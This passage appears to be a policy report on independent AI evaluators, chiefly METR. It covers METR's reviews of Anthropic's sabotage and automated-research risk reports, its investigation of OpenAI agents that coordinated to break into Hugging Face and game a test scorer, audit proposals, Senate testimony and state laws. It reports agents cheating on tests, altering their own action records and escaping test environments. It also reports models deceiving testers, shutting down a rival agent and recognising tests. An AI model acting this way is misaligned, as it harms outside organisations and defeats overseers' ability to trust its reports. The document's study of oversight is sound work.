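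Outside evaluators can also keep their tasks out of a developer's training data, though the developer's own team may find it harder to prove that its tasks stayed out. When METR tests openly released models, it uses only providers that agree not to store its private tasks.

Independence doesn't help evaluators create longer tasks, measure more accurately how long people take, or stop a model from recognising a test. Publishing the data helps more than independence does with errors of method, because people such as ErnestScribbler can then redo the analysis without METR's permission. Independence can help or hurt elicitation. A developer's staff know the model best but may not try very hard to find a dangerous ability that would delay its release. Outsiders have less reason to hold back, but they also have less time and experience with the model. It would probably work better for both groups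 to test the model and share their methods with each other than to rely on either group alone.

Only the developer knows which version of a model it will release. In both of METR's 2026 model evaluations, the developer could also influence the text. Anthropic could edit the Opus 5.5 summary before METR approved the final wording. The GPT-5.6 Sol report needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

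## Checking developers' safety claims and investigating incidents

Judging a model's risk takes an argument as well as test results. Anthropic makes this argument in its risk reports, and METR reviews parts of them. METR starts from the company's claim, for example that a model is very unlikely to sabotage its developer. It checks whether the evidence is accurate and the reasoning is sound, looks for important omissions, and judges whether the redactions are justified.

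A review can find faults that testing the model would not reveal. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The company then told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the model was probably less capable than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

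But a reviewer mostly works with facts that the developer already knows. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the website rud.is, notes that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen requests, and then retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risks. Anyone who relied on the company's earlier account of those filters would have missed the gap too.

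### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, which they defined as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complicated tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They then examined nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models.

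According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its reviewers read the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team and sample data from earlier safety tests, and interviewed key employees. They asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument depended on. They followed up on some of the answers, and asked how the company had checked its monitors' accuracy and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

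METR agreed with the conclusion. Its main objection was to Anthropic's expectation that a model with harmful goals would reveal them in its written reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on such goals by something like instinct, without writing them down. It considered this unlikely, and Opus 4 was not capable enough for the possibility to matter much.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems with Anthropic's report. Anthropic fixed many of them in the text and answered others privately. The final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant problems, some of them new. Private answers can satisfy METR, but they do not strengthen the published argument.

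### March 2026: the same conclusion with more doubts

Anthropic made much the same claim about Opus 4.6, and METR again agreed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* draws on an unredacted copy of the report, including five passages hidden from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Some answers led METR to withdraw or soften its objections. For example, Anthropic's scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them, but Anthropic replied that it had also done a basic human check of those.

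METR was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many test scenarios as artificial and knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also saw little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do alone. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not trust to catch dangerous new abilities.

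METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is reasonable to use, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model. It is also weaker evidence against rare problems than against common ones, since a few weeks without a major incident would be likely even if the chance of disaster were one in a hundred a year.

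Anthropic had revised its report by the time METR finished its review, so METR published separate reviews of the versions it received on 11 February and 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version.

### METR's objections in May

METR next reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. This section addresses the risk that AI systems could take over research and produce dangerous technologies, including better AI, faster than people could make them safe. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model was very low. METR, which had access to non-public material, concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

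Several objections concerned a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. METR thought the sample was too small. For example, if a company asked 20 randomly chosen employees whether they had seen a particular warning sign and all said no, as many as 14% of its staff could still have seen it, at the usual 95% confidence level.

METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions and to the lack of finer answer options. For example, somebody who saves an hour a week and somebody who has handed over half the job might both answer "no" when asked whether a model can replace a researcher, so the answers would not show small steps towards automation until they had added up to a large one.

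People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR's randomised trial of programmers had shown. Those programmers overestimated the help, but one trial can't show that every group does, so employees who report little benefit aren't necessarily right. Anthropic's staff answer different questions about a model their employer built, and METR argued that such surveys are hard to calibrate at all.

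Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter, since in the invented survey of 20 people a single "yes" would raise the upper limit from 14% to about 22%. Only somebody with access to the underlying answers is likely to find this sort of mistake.

The most important objection, unrelated to the survey, was that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research but had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before then. If AI doubled the pace, two years of progress would happen in one, and people trying to make the new systems safe would have half as long to do it, even if humans were still in charge of every project.

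METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the company's evidence. It also relied on its own tests and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* takes into account changes Anthropic proposed to the section, but still finds the support inadequate. METR advised readers to use its review of the original section.

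### The August risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026 and raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* describes some of the evidence behind the change. In controlled experiments designed to bring out bad behaviour, Claude Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work, tried to get around the limits of its test environment and shut down a rival agent.

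The company also conceded that its models might recognise tests more often than its researchers believed. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company said this could weaken the evidence from behavioural tests. METR had made the same complaint in March.

METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's newsletter *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

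The section on automated research was more contentious. It now addressed partial acceleration, which METR had found missing in May. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI. Anthropic rated the risk as low, but less confidently than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the risk was low but found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

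METR itself estimated that the pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI probably caused most of the increase. This doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic, because the company compared research with and without AI, while METR compared two periods, and more computing power or staff could explain part of the difference between those periods. METR's data also extended a few months later than Anthropic's.

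The review had called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold, but Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish, responding to METR's wider assessment, said that many of its conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat quoted him promising that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to its safety policy.

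### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

A developer has less control over the subject of an incident investigation, because the incident has already happened, but it can still control the records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI.

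METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Most are very long, and many run to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading, so one person working full time would need about 35 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. METR took no payment for the work, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits to analyse the data with OpenAI's models, since it could hardly have read the data unaided.

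The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while they took a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them found the message board and used it to share work, hand out assignments and recruit one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the group had done things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done.

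The agents' main motive was to cheat on the test. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to find the answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their results, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

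At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In the cases METR examined, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. METR found no larger deception but could not rule one out, because a successful one might leave no trace.

### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that their break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could not investigate either subject. They also agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of the company's own investigation.

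OpenAI also selected the first records the team saw, about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of a break-in. From those alone, the team could not have judged how many agents had stayed out of the attack. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this it estimated that well over 95% of messages came from agents in its data, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Tracing a random sample like this is a good way for an outsider to check whether a company has handed over everything relevant.

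More awkwardly, the team delegated most of the analysis to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. The assistants made mistakes that people missed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One assistant failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR saw no sign that the assistants had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

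This weakens the findings about motive more than those about coordination. The message board shows directly that agents exchanged assignments, but to explain why they did so, METR had to interpret fragments of reasoning selected by other AI agents. That selection may have made the attackers look more reasonable or better organised than they were. Using a different developer's model for some of the analysis would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed it.

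OpenAI could redact non-public information other than the general terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. It admitted that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected some decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its main conclusions.

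### METR's plan for incident investigations

METR had published its view of a proper investigation on 28 July, one day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators should establish what the agents did and why, and then find the causes in how the developer trained them. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

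The work at OpenAI was a narrow investigation by this standard.

| Question in METR's plan | Covered at OpenAI? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | Yes | Mostly a research model not intended for release, during a hacking test |
| What safeguards were active? | Partly | The filters against hacking were off, but METR did not assess whether they would have worked |
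| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Yes | From cheating on the test to attacking Hugging Face for clues |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes | Some altered records in small trials |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes | Extensively |
| Was this part of a wider pattern? | No | |
| Would they have done worse things in other circumstances? | No | |
| What in their training caused it, and would the planned fixes work? | No | |

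OpenAI added the question of whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer was yes, because impossible tasks encourage cheating. That is useful to anyone who designs tests, but it may also make the attack look like an accident of one badly built benchmark. Without answers to the last three questions in the table, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the same agents would behave as badly in ordinary work.

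Six days was too short to answer the questions about training. Investigators may have to compare versions of a model from different stages of training, or train new ones to see whether the behaviour returns. But OpenAI let the team in while it was still investigating, and an early visit makes it easier to question staff and ask for records before anyone deletes them. A sensible arrangement would be a quick first investigation with a commitment to a longer one, but OpenAI agreed only to the quick one.

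In September 2026, Anthropic arranged for METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion article in The Blaze. The article also quotes Anthropic as allowing METR to continue for "as much time as it deems necessary". The eight weeks would have ended in early November, but METR had not listed a report on the incidents by 5 November.

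### Whether reviews make developers look safer than they are

Critics call such arrangements safety-washing, meaning that a developer uses an evaluator's reputation to look more careful than it is. The Blaze argues that METR's links to effective altruism and to Amodei's social circle make it a poor judge of Anthropic, though it doesn't identify any finding that those links distorted. METR's reviews are better evidence of how well it judges Anthropic than those links are.

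| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR on the argument | METR on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage | Mostly sound | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage | Significant weaknesses | Agreed |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research | Inadequate | Agreed, because of other evidence |
| 20 October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment | Questioned the method | Agreed |
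| 5 November 2026 | Low risk from automated research | Understated the acceleration | Agreed, but saw a threshold as plausibly crossed |

METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning more and more sharply, but has agreed with its conclusion every time. The last column could be evidence that METR is too lenient, especially the entry for May, when METR supplied the evidence that Anthropic's argument lacked. But an honest reviewer would have reached the same conclusions if the risks were low, and few people claim that Opus 4 was close to causing a catastrophe. The record can't show whether METR is too lenient until it reviews a model that poses a serious risk.

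The unfavourable reviews show that METR will criticise a company it depends on for access, and that Anthropic will tolerate the criticism. They may also have changed what Anthropic reports. In May, METR complained that Anthropic had not reported on partial acceleration. Anthropic did so in August, although its research had sped up so much by then that it might have done so anyway. Anthropic also kept inviting METR back after May, which suggests that it wanted more than good publicity.

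Safety-washing is more likely when other people repeat the results. The statement "METR agrees that the risk is very low" is true of the May review but leaves out its most important finding. When financial auditors cannot fully support the accounts, they can issue a qualified opinion, which is a standard warning to readers. Readers can get a similar warning from METR's separate verdicts on argument and conclusion, but only if developers that cite a review have to quote both.

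The reviews also come too late to affect a launch. METR reviewed Opus 4 about five months after its release and Opus 4.6 after the public had used it for weeks or months. A favourable review may reassure people about the next model, which METR has not yet examined. Anthropic tries to limit this problem by stating which future models an assessment covers, but in March METR only "mostly" agreed that the low rating would apply to them.

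It would also help if someone other than the managers responsible for a model could order the review. At Anthropic, this could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but didn't, and he would want it to do so next time. If the trust ordered reviews routinely, METR would have less reason to fear that a harsh one might be its last. The trust still could not make Anthropic withdraw a model, and METR's disagreement could influence that decision only through the company's directors, its customers or the law.

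## How findings, advice and standards influence policy

Nonprofit evaluators can't compel anyone to act, so their work matters only if somebody with power uses it, such as a manager deciding whether to release a model, an official drafting guidance or a senator questioning witnesses. Evaluators can also help governments with technical work, co-write standards, and publish findings that put public pressure on companies. These activities are easy to document, but evidence that they changed a decision is much rarer and often comes from the company that made the decision.

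### Findings that changed a model or its safeguards

Government testers have produced some of the best-documented changes. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who exploited them could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The center also published its own account of the work, so OpenAI is not the only source.

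There is less evidence of nonprofits' influence. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, then still a nonprofit evaluator, had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even within the company. Anthropic released a later version and said that it had largely fixed the problem, though the evidence for this came from Anthropic itself. Anthropic's own tests had also found similar behaviour, so it might have fixed the model without Apollo's advice.

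METR had a smaller but better-documented effect on the experiments behind OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Anyone can download and retrain these models, so OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make them. METR reviewed the method and published its recommendations in October 2025, with details of OpenAI's follow-up. OpenAI reported acting on about half of what its outside reviewers recommended, partly by running new experiments. The review improved the evidence behind the release, but it is harder to show that the review could have stopped the release.

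Some decisions are even harder to trace. Dario Amodei has defended Anthropic by citing its delay of the Mythos model as one of several costly choices. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these choices were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them, in ways the public couldn't always see. Developers could make such claims easier to check by publishing what outside evaluators recommended before each release and how the company responded, as OpenAI partly did for gpt-oss.

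### Advice to governments

METR has answered at least five requests for comment from American agencies. In 2024, it asked the US AI Safety Institute to say more in its draft guidance about how to draw out a model's full abilities and how to make safeguards robust. It also suggested changes to a proposed Commerce Department rule that would have required developers to report on their most advanced models. The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on in January 2025.

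Even when a government does what an evaluator asked, it may have had other reasons. In March 2025, METR sent the White House its priorities for the national AI Action Plan. The plan, published that July, called for more AI evaluation, but the White House had received more than 10,000 comments, many from organisations with far more influence than METR.

Technical help probably has more effect than formal comments, though less of it is on the public record. Besides its contract with the European AI Office, METR joined the consortium that advised the US AI Safety Institute. Officials who use an evaluator's tools, such as METR's Hawk, also adopt some of the evaluator's assumptions, for example about how to score a run in which the model cheated, and may never debate them. This is a reason for evaluators to publish their tools and for governments to use more than one supplier.

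### Responsible scaling policies, from proposal to law

METR's most influential idea is probably the responsible scaling policy. A test for dangerous abilities achieves little if nobody has decided in advance what to do when a model passes it. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that each developer state in writing which abilities its current safeguards could handle, how it would test for more dangerous ones, and when it would stop deploying or training models until its safeguards improved.

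For example, a developer might promise to protect its models from theft by organised criminals before training a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If a test showed that a model had this ability before the protection was ready, the developer would have to pause.

| Date | What happened | METR's part |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic published the first such policy | Documented, because Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach |
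| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals published its description of the idea | Its own work |
| December 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies | Inferred from the timing and the similar content |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies | Inferred |
| August 2024 to December 2025 | METR published and updated a comparison of the policies | Its own work |
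| 2025 | An EU code of practice and a California law called for written safety frameworks | Inferred |

Anthropic's acknowledgement is the most important evidence of METR's influence, because the dates alone would suggest that METR was describing something Anthropic had already done. It is also unusually good evidence, since companies have little reason to credit others for their own safety policies.

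METR helped create the idea of frontier safety policies, but nobody has shown how much it contributed to their spread. By December 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with such policies and found that the policies shared elements such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection of models against theft, and conditions for halting deployment. But the companies may have copied Anthropic or responded to the British government, which asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

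Developers have since weakened the promise to stop. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026 with the third version of its policy. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that this version abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk.

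Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. This worry is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise. A commitment that lapses whenever competitors are close gives little protection in a race, when people would most need it. The third version also put more weight on published risk reports, including those METR now reviews. What remains of METR's idea is thus more a duty to test and report than a limit on what developers may build.

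Turning the policies into law has not fully fixed this. California's law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but lets them choose most of the limits. Calvin also accused Anthropic of writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on its internal use of models. If he is right, a company can put its more ambitious promises in a document that regulators don't enforce.

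### AVERI and the plan for AI audits

Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years, most recently advising on its readiness for human-like AI. He left in October 2024 and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits and researches standards for them but doesn't conduct them itself. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed to employ 14 people for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

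Unlike an audit firm, AVERI wouldn't profit directly from a rule requiring audits, but some of its donors might. They include the AI Underwriting Company, which insures against AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with. AVERI also takes donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, provided they aren't executives. METR refuses gifts from current employees, but AVERI has less need for such a strict rule because it is a think tank that doesn't judge individual companies.

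Brundage and more than 30 co-authors published the plan for audits, *Frontier AI Auditing*, on the day AVERI launched. Its main new idea is a set of four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information. They rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company.
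- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less for granted and to cover the company's systems, procedures and risks more fully.
- **AAL-4** would allow auditors to rule out any significant deception by the company. Kahn describes this as "treaty grade", meaning strong enough for countries to rely on in an international agreement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think nobody can yet carry out the top two levels. METR's access inside Anthropic seems closest to the second level, but each of its assessments there has covered only one kind of risk.

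A full audit would cover criminals' misuse of models, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Including the last category partly addresses the criticism that evaluators care only about catastrophes. Auditors would choose their own measures and could change the scope if they found something unexpected. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company's board would receive the full report even if the public saw a redacted one.

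Each conclusion would also expire when its assumptions stopped being true. Suppose an auditor finds that a model is safe to use inside a company because people approve all its changes to important software. If the company later lets the model make those changes alone, the finding should lapse automatically, even if it is only a week old. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring for such changes and new reviews after major releases or incidents.

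They don't think this has to wait for a law requiring audits. Governments could refuse to buy AI systems from developers that hadn't passed one. Brundage told Kahn that insurers, investors and large business customers could make similar demands. These groups could act sooner than a legislature, but they would mainly want to limit their own losses. An insurer might care much more about faulty software than about a disaster large enough to bankrupt it anyway.

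It is too early to credit the plan with a change in policy. In September 2026, leading developers agreed in the White House accord to use external auditors, as AVERI had wanted, but the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier is a more obvious cause. The plan did bring together much of the field, with co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, though they didn't necessarily endorse every recommendation.

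### Painter's testimony to the Senate

The attack also gave METR its largest political audience when its president, Chris Painter, testified before a subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Paul Ohm, a law professor, among the other witnesses. Sam Altman of OpenAI declined an invitation to testify, so the senators heard about the company's incident mostly from outsiders.

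Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the hacking test, so only about 7% of them took part in the attack.

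According to Akshaya Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026), Painter urged the government and companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents misbehave. He explained that agents do too much work, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to watch them. METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

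Several senators supported more public reporting, but the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in making developers pay for damage their agents cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he used the hearing to promote upcoming legislation to do this. METR's evidence helped Hawley make his case, even though Painter had mainly asked for something else. Other senators worried that strict rules would help China, and the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

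The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim, has since joined Mark Warner and Brian Schatz in introducing a wider bill, an AI risk management and security act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The article says the bill came amid worries about rogue agents and rising public anxiety. Kim heard Painter's evidence, but this doesn't show that the evidence led to the bill.

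In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin saw signs after the November elections that large majorities in both parties might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress. He also warned that the president could veto a strong AI bill. Mandatory reporting to Congress would go further than voluntary disclosure, but it might not give the public the information Painter asked for.

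Campaigners have also used the findings. *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an article in Common Dreams, cites the investigation by METR and Redwood to argue for limits on agents' powers, such as the power to spend money or change important software. The article responded to a bill that would ban AI systems more capable than people. The findings support these limits more than they support the ban, because the agents did harm through the access they had, without needing to be smarter than people at everything.

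### Can alarming results backfire?

Leicht worries about frightening results becoming routine. He argues that developers can benefit from them, because a model that can plan a deception or help with a cyberattack sounds impressive to customers and investors. Developers decide which tests to feature in their system cards and which evaluators get access, so they can favour tests that make their models look powerful. The press and social media then give the most attention to the most dramatic results, even if the model rarely behaves as it did in those tests.

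If a developer releases a model despite an evaluator's warning and nothing terrible happens, people learn to ignore the next warning. Leicht argues that if current models are seriously dangerous, evaluators should openly oppose their release. If the tests only show where the technology is heading, evaluators should say so and tone down their warnings. When he wrote, before the incidents of 2026, he thought the tests only showed where the technology was heading.

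Leicht also notes that people read the same result in opposite ways. People who already worry about AI notice that a model deceived its testers, while sceptics notice that the testers set up the situation. Findings can also lose detail in testimony. At the Senate hearing, a senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret, and Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He then explained that researchers had found one OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. That finding is worrying, but it is much narrower than the short answer suggests on its own.

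Alarming results can advertise a developer's models, but they can also create political trouble for the developer. The attack on Hugging Face showed how capable OpenAI's agents were, and it also led to a Senate hearing for OpenAI and calls for strict liability. Developers probably gain most from results that sound dangerous but haven't yet hurt anyone. Real incidents can also renew attention to evaluators' warnings that people had learned to ignore, since nobody can dismiss a real incident as a situation that testers invented. But that doesn't help if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

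METR has avoided some of the habits that Leicht criticises. It refused to endorse a very long time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in its reviews of Anthropic it states whether it thinks the current risk is low, even when it criticises the company's argument. Leicht would like evaluators, or somebody who combines their findings, to go further and recommend how widely to release a model, from unrestricted release to no release. Clear recommendations would make it easier to see whether companies ignore them and who had raised false alarms, which might make evaluators more careful with their warnings.

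A recommendation to delay a model requires judgments about how much risk is acceptable and what benefits the public would lose by waiting, as well as measurements. Evaluators have no special authority on those judgments. A safer first step would be for a public body or the developer's board to decide what level of risk calls for delay, and for the evaluator to report whether the model exceeds it.

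### Measurement and advocacy

At the Senate hearing, Painter described what investigators had found in records of the attack, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, gave a forecast. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, estimated a chance of about 50% that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028, and made clear that this was a personal guess. Senators can use both, but they can check only Painter's evidence against transcripts.

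Epoch AI tries to separate fact from opinion. Its newsletter labels more opinionated articles as representing only their authors' views, which lets researchers speak freely without committing their employer to a position. But readers may not distinguish an organisation's views from those of its leaders. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends that governments make audits a condition of some purchases. Few readers will study the paper's note that authorship doesn't imply an employer's endorsement.

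METR helped propose the policies whose thresholds it now checks at Anthropic. People who know how tests work are well placed to say which rules a regulator could enforce, but helping to propose these policies also gives METR a stake in them. It can reduce worries about that stake by publishing its criteria before it sees the evidence, and by letting people who had no part in proposing a policy judge whether a company has complied with it.

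American tax law limits how much charities can lobby but doesn't require them to be neutral on legislation. Charities may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying can't be a substantial part of their work. Because "substantial part" is vague, most can choose a fixed spending limit instead. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable work each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. They can spend no more than a quarter of that limit on urging the public to contact legislators.

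AVERI planned to spend about $6.5 million a year. If it chose the fixed limit and all of that spending counted in the calculation, it could spend $475,000 a year on lobbying, made up of $225,000 for the first $1.5 million and $250,000 for the other $5 million. The hypothetical 30-person evaluator, with a budget of $16.92 million, could spend about $996,000, which is almost the maximum and would pay for several full-time lobbyists.

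Much of what evaluators do to influence policy doesn't count towards the lobbying limit. Comments to an agency about its rules or guidance aren't lobbying on legislation, so METR's five responses normally wouldn't count. Testimony given at a committee's written request and research reports that discuss the evidence fully and fairly normally wouldn't count either, even if a report supports a particular bill. An evaluator could therefore campaign for policies it favours for years without breaking the law, but it has to set itself a stricter rule if it wants critics of those policies to trust its measurements.

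## Legal roles for independent evaluators

A law can strengthen outside evaluators in three ways. It can recognise them by certifying that they are competent and independent. It can require developers to use them. It can attach consequences to their work, for example by fining a developer that avoids an audit or strengthening the legal defence of one that passes.

By December 2026, California, Connecticut and Illinois had passed laws that do some of these three things, but no state had done them all. Two proposals in Congress would go further. Several of these laws and proposals call a recognised evaluator an independent verification organisation, or IVO.

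| Law or proposal | Who it covers | Is assessment compulsory? | Who approves evaluators | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want an official designation | No | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls that state law requires | No, but auditors must register | The same agency keeps the register but endorses nobody | Registration from 1 January 2029 |
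| Connecticut pilot | Up to five verifiers, and companies that volunteer | No | Commissioner of consumer protection | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Yes, every year | Nobody; the developer chooses | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Very large frontier developers | Yes, every six months | Department of Commerce | Introduced in July 2026 |
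| Great American AI Act | Frontier models | Audits every six months | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

No evaluator yet holds a designation under any of these schemes. California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. Connecticut's pilot starts nine months later. So far, Virginia has only commissioned a study of IVOs, and Ohio has only a bill for a voluntary licence.

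### California's designation and register

The source of SB 813 was Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside checks on AI companies, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026.

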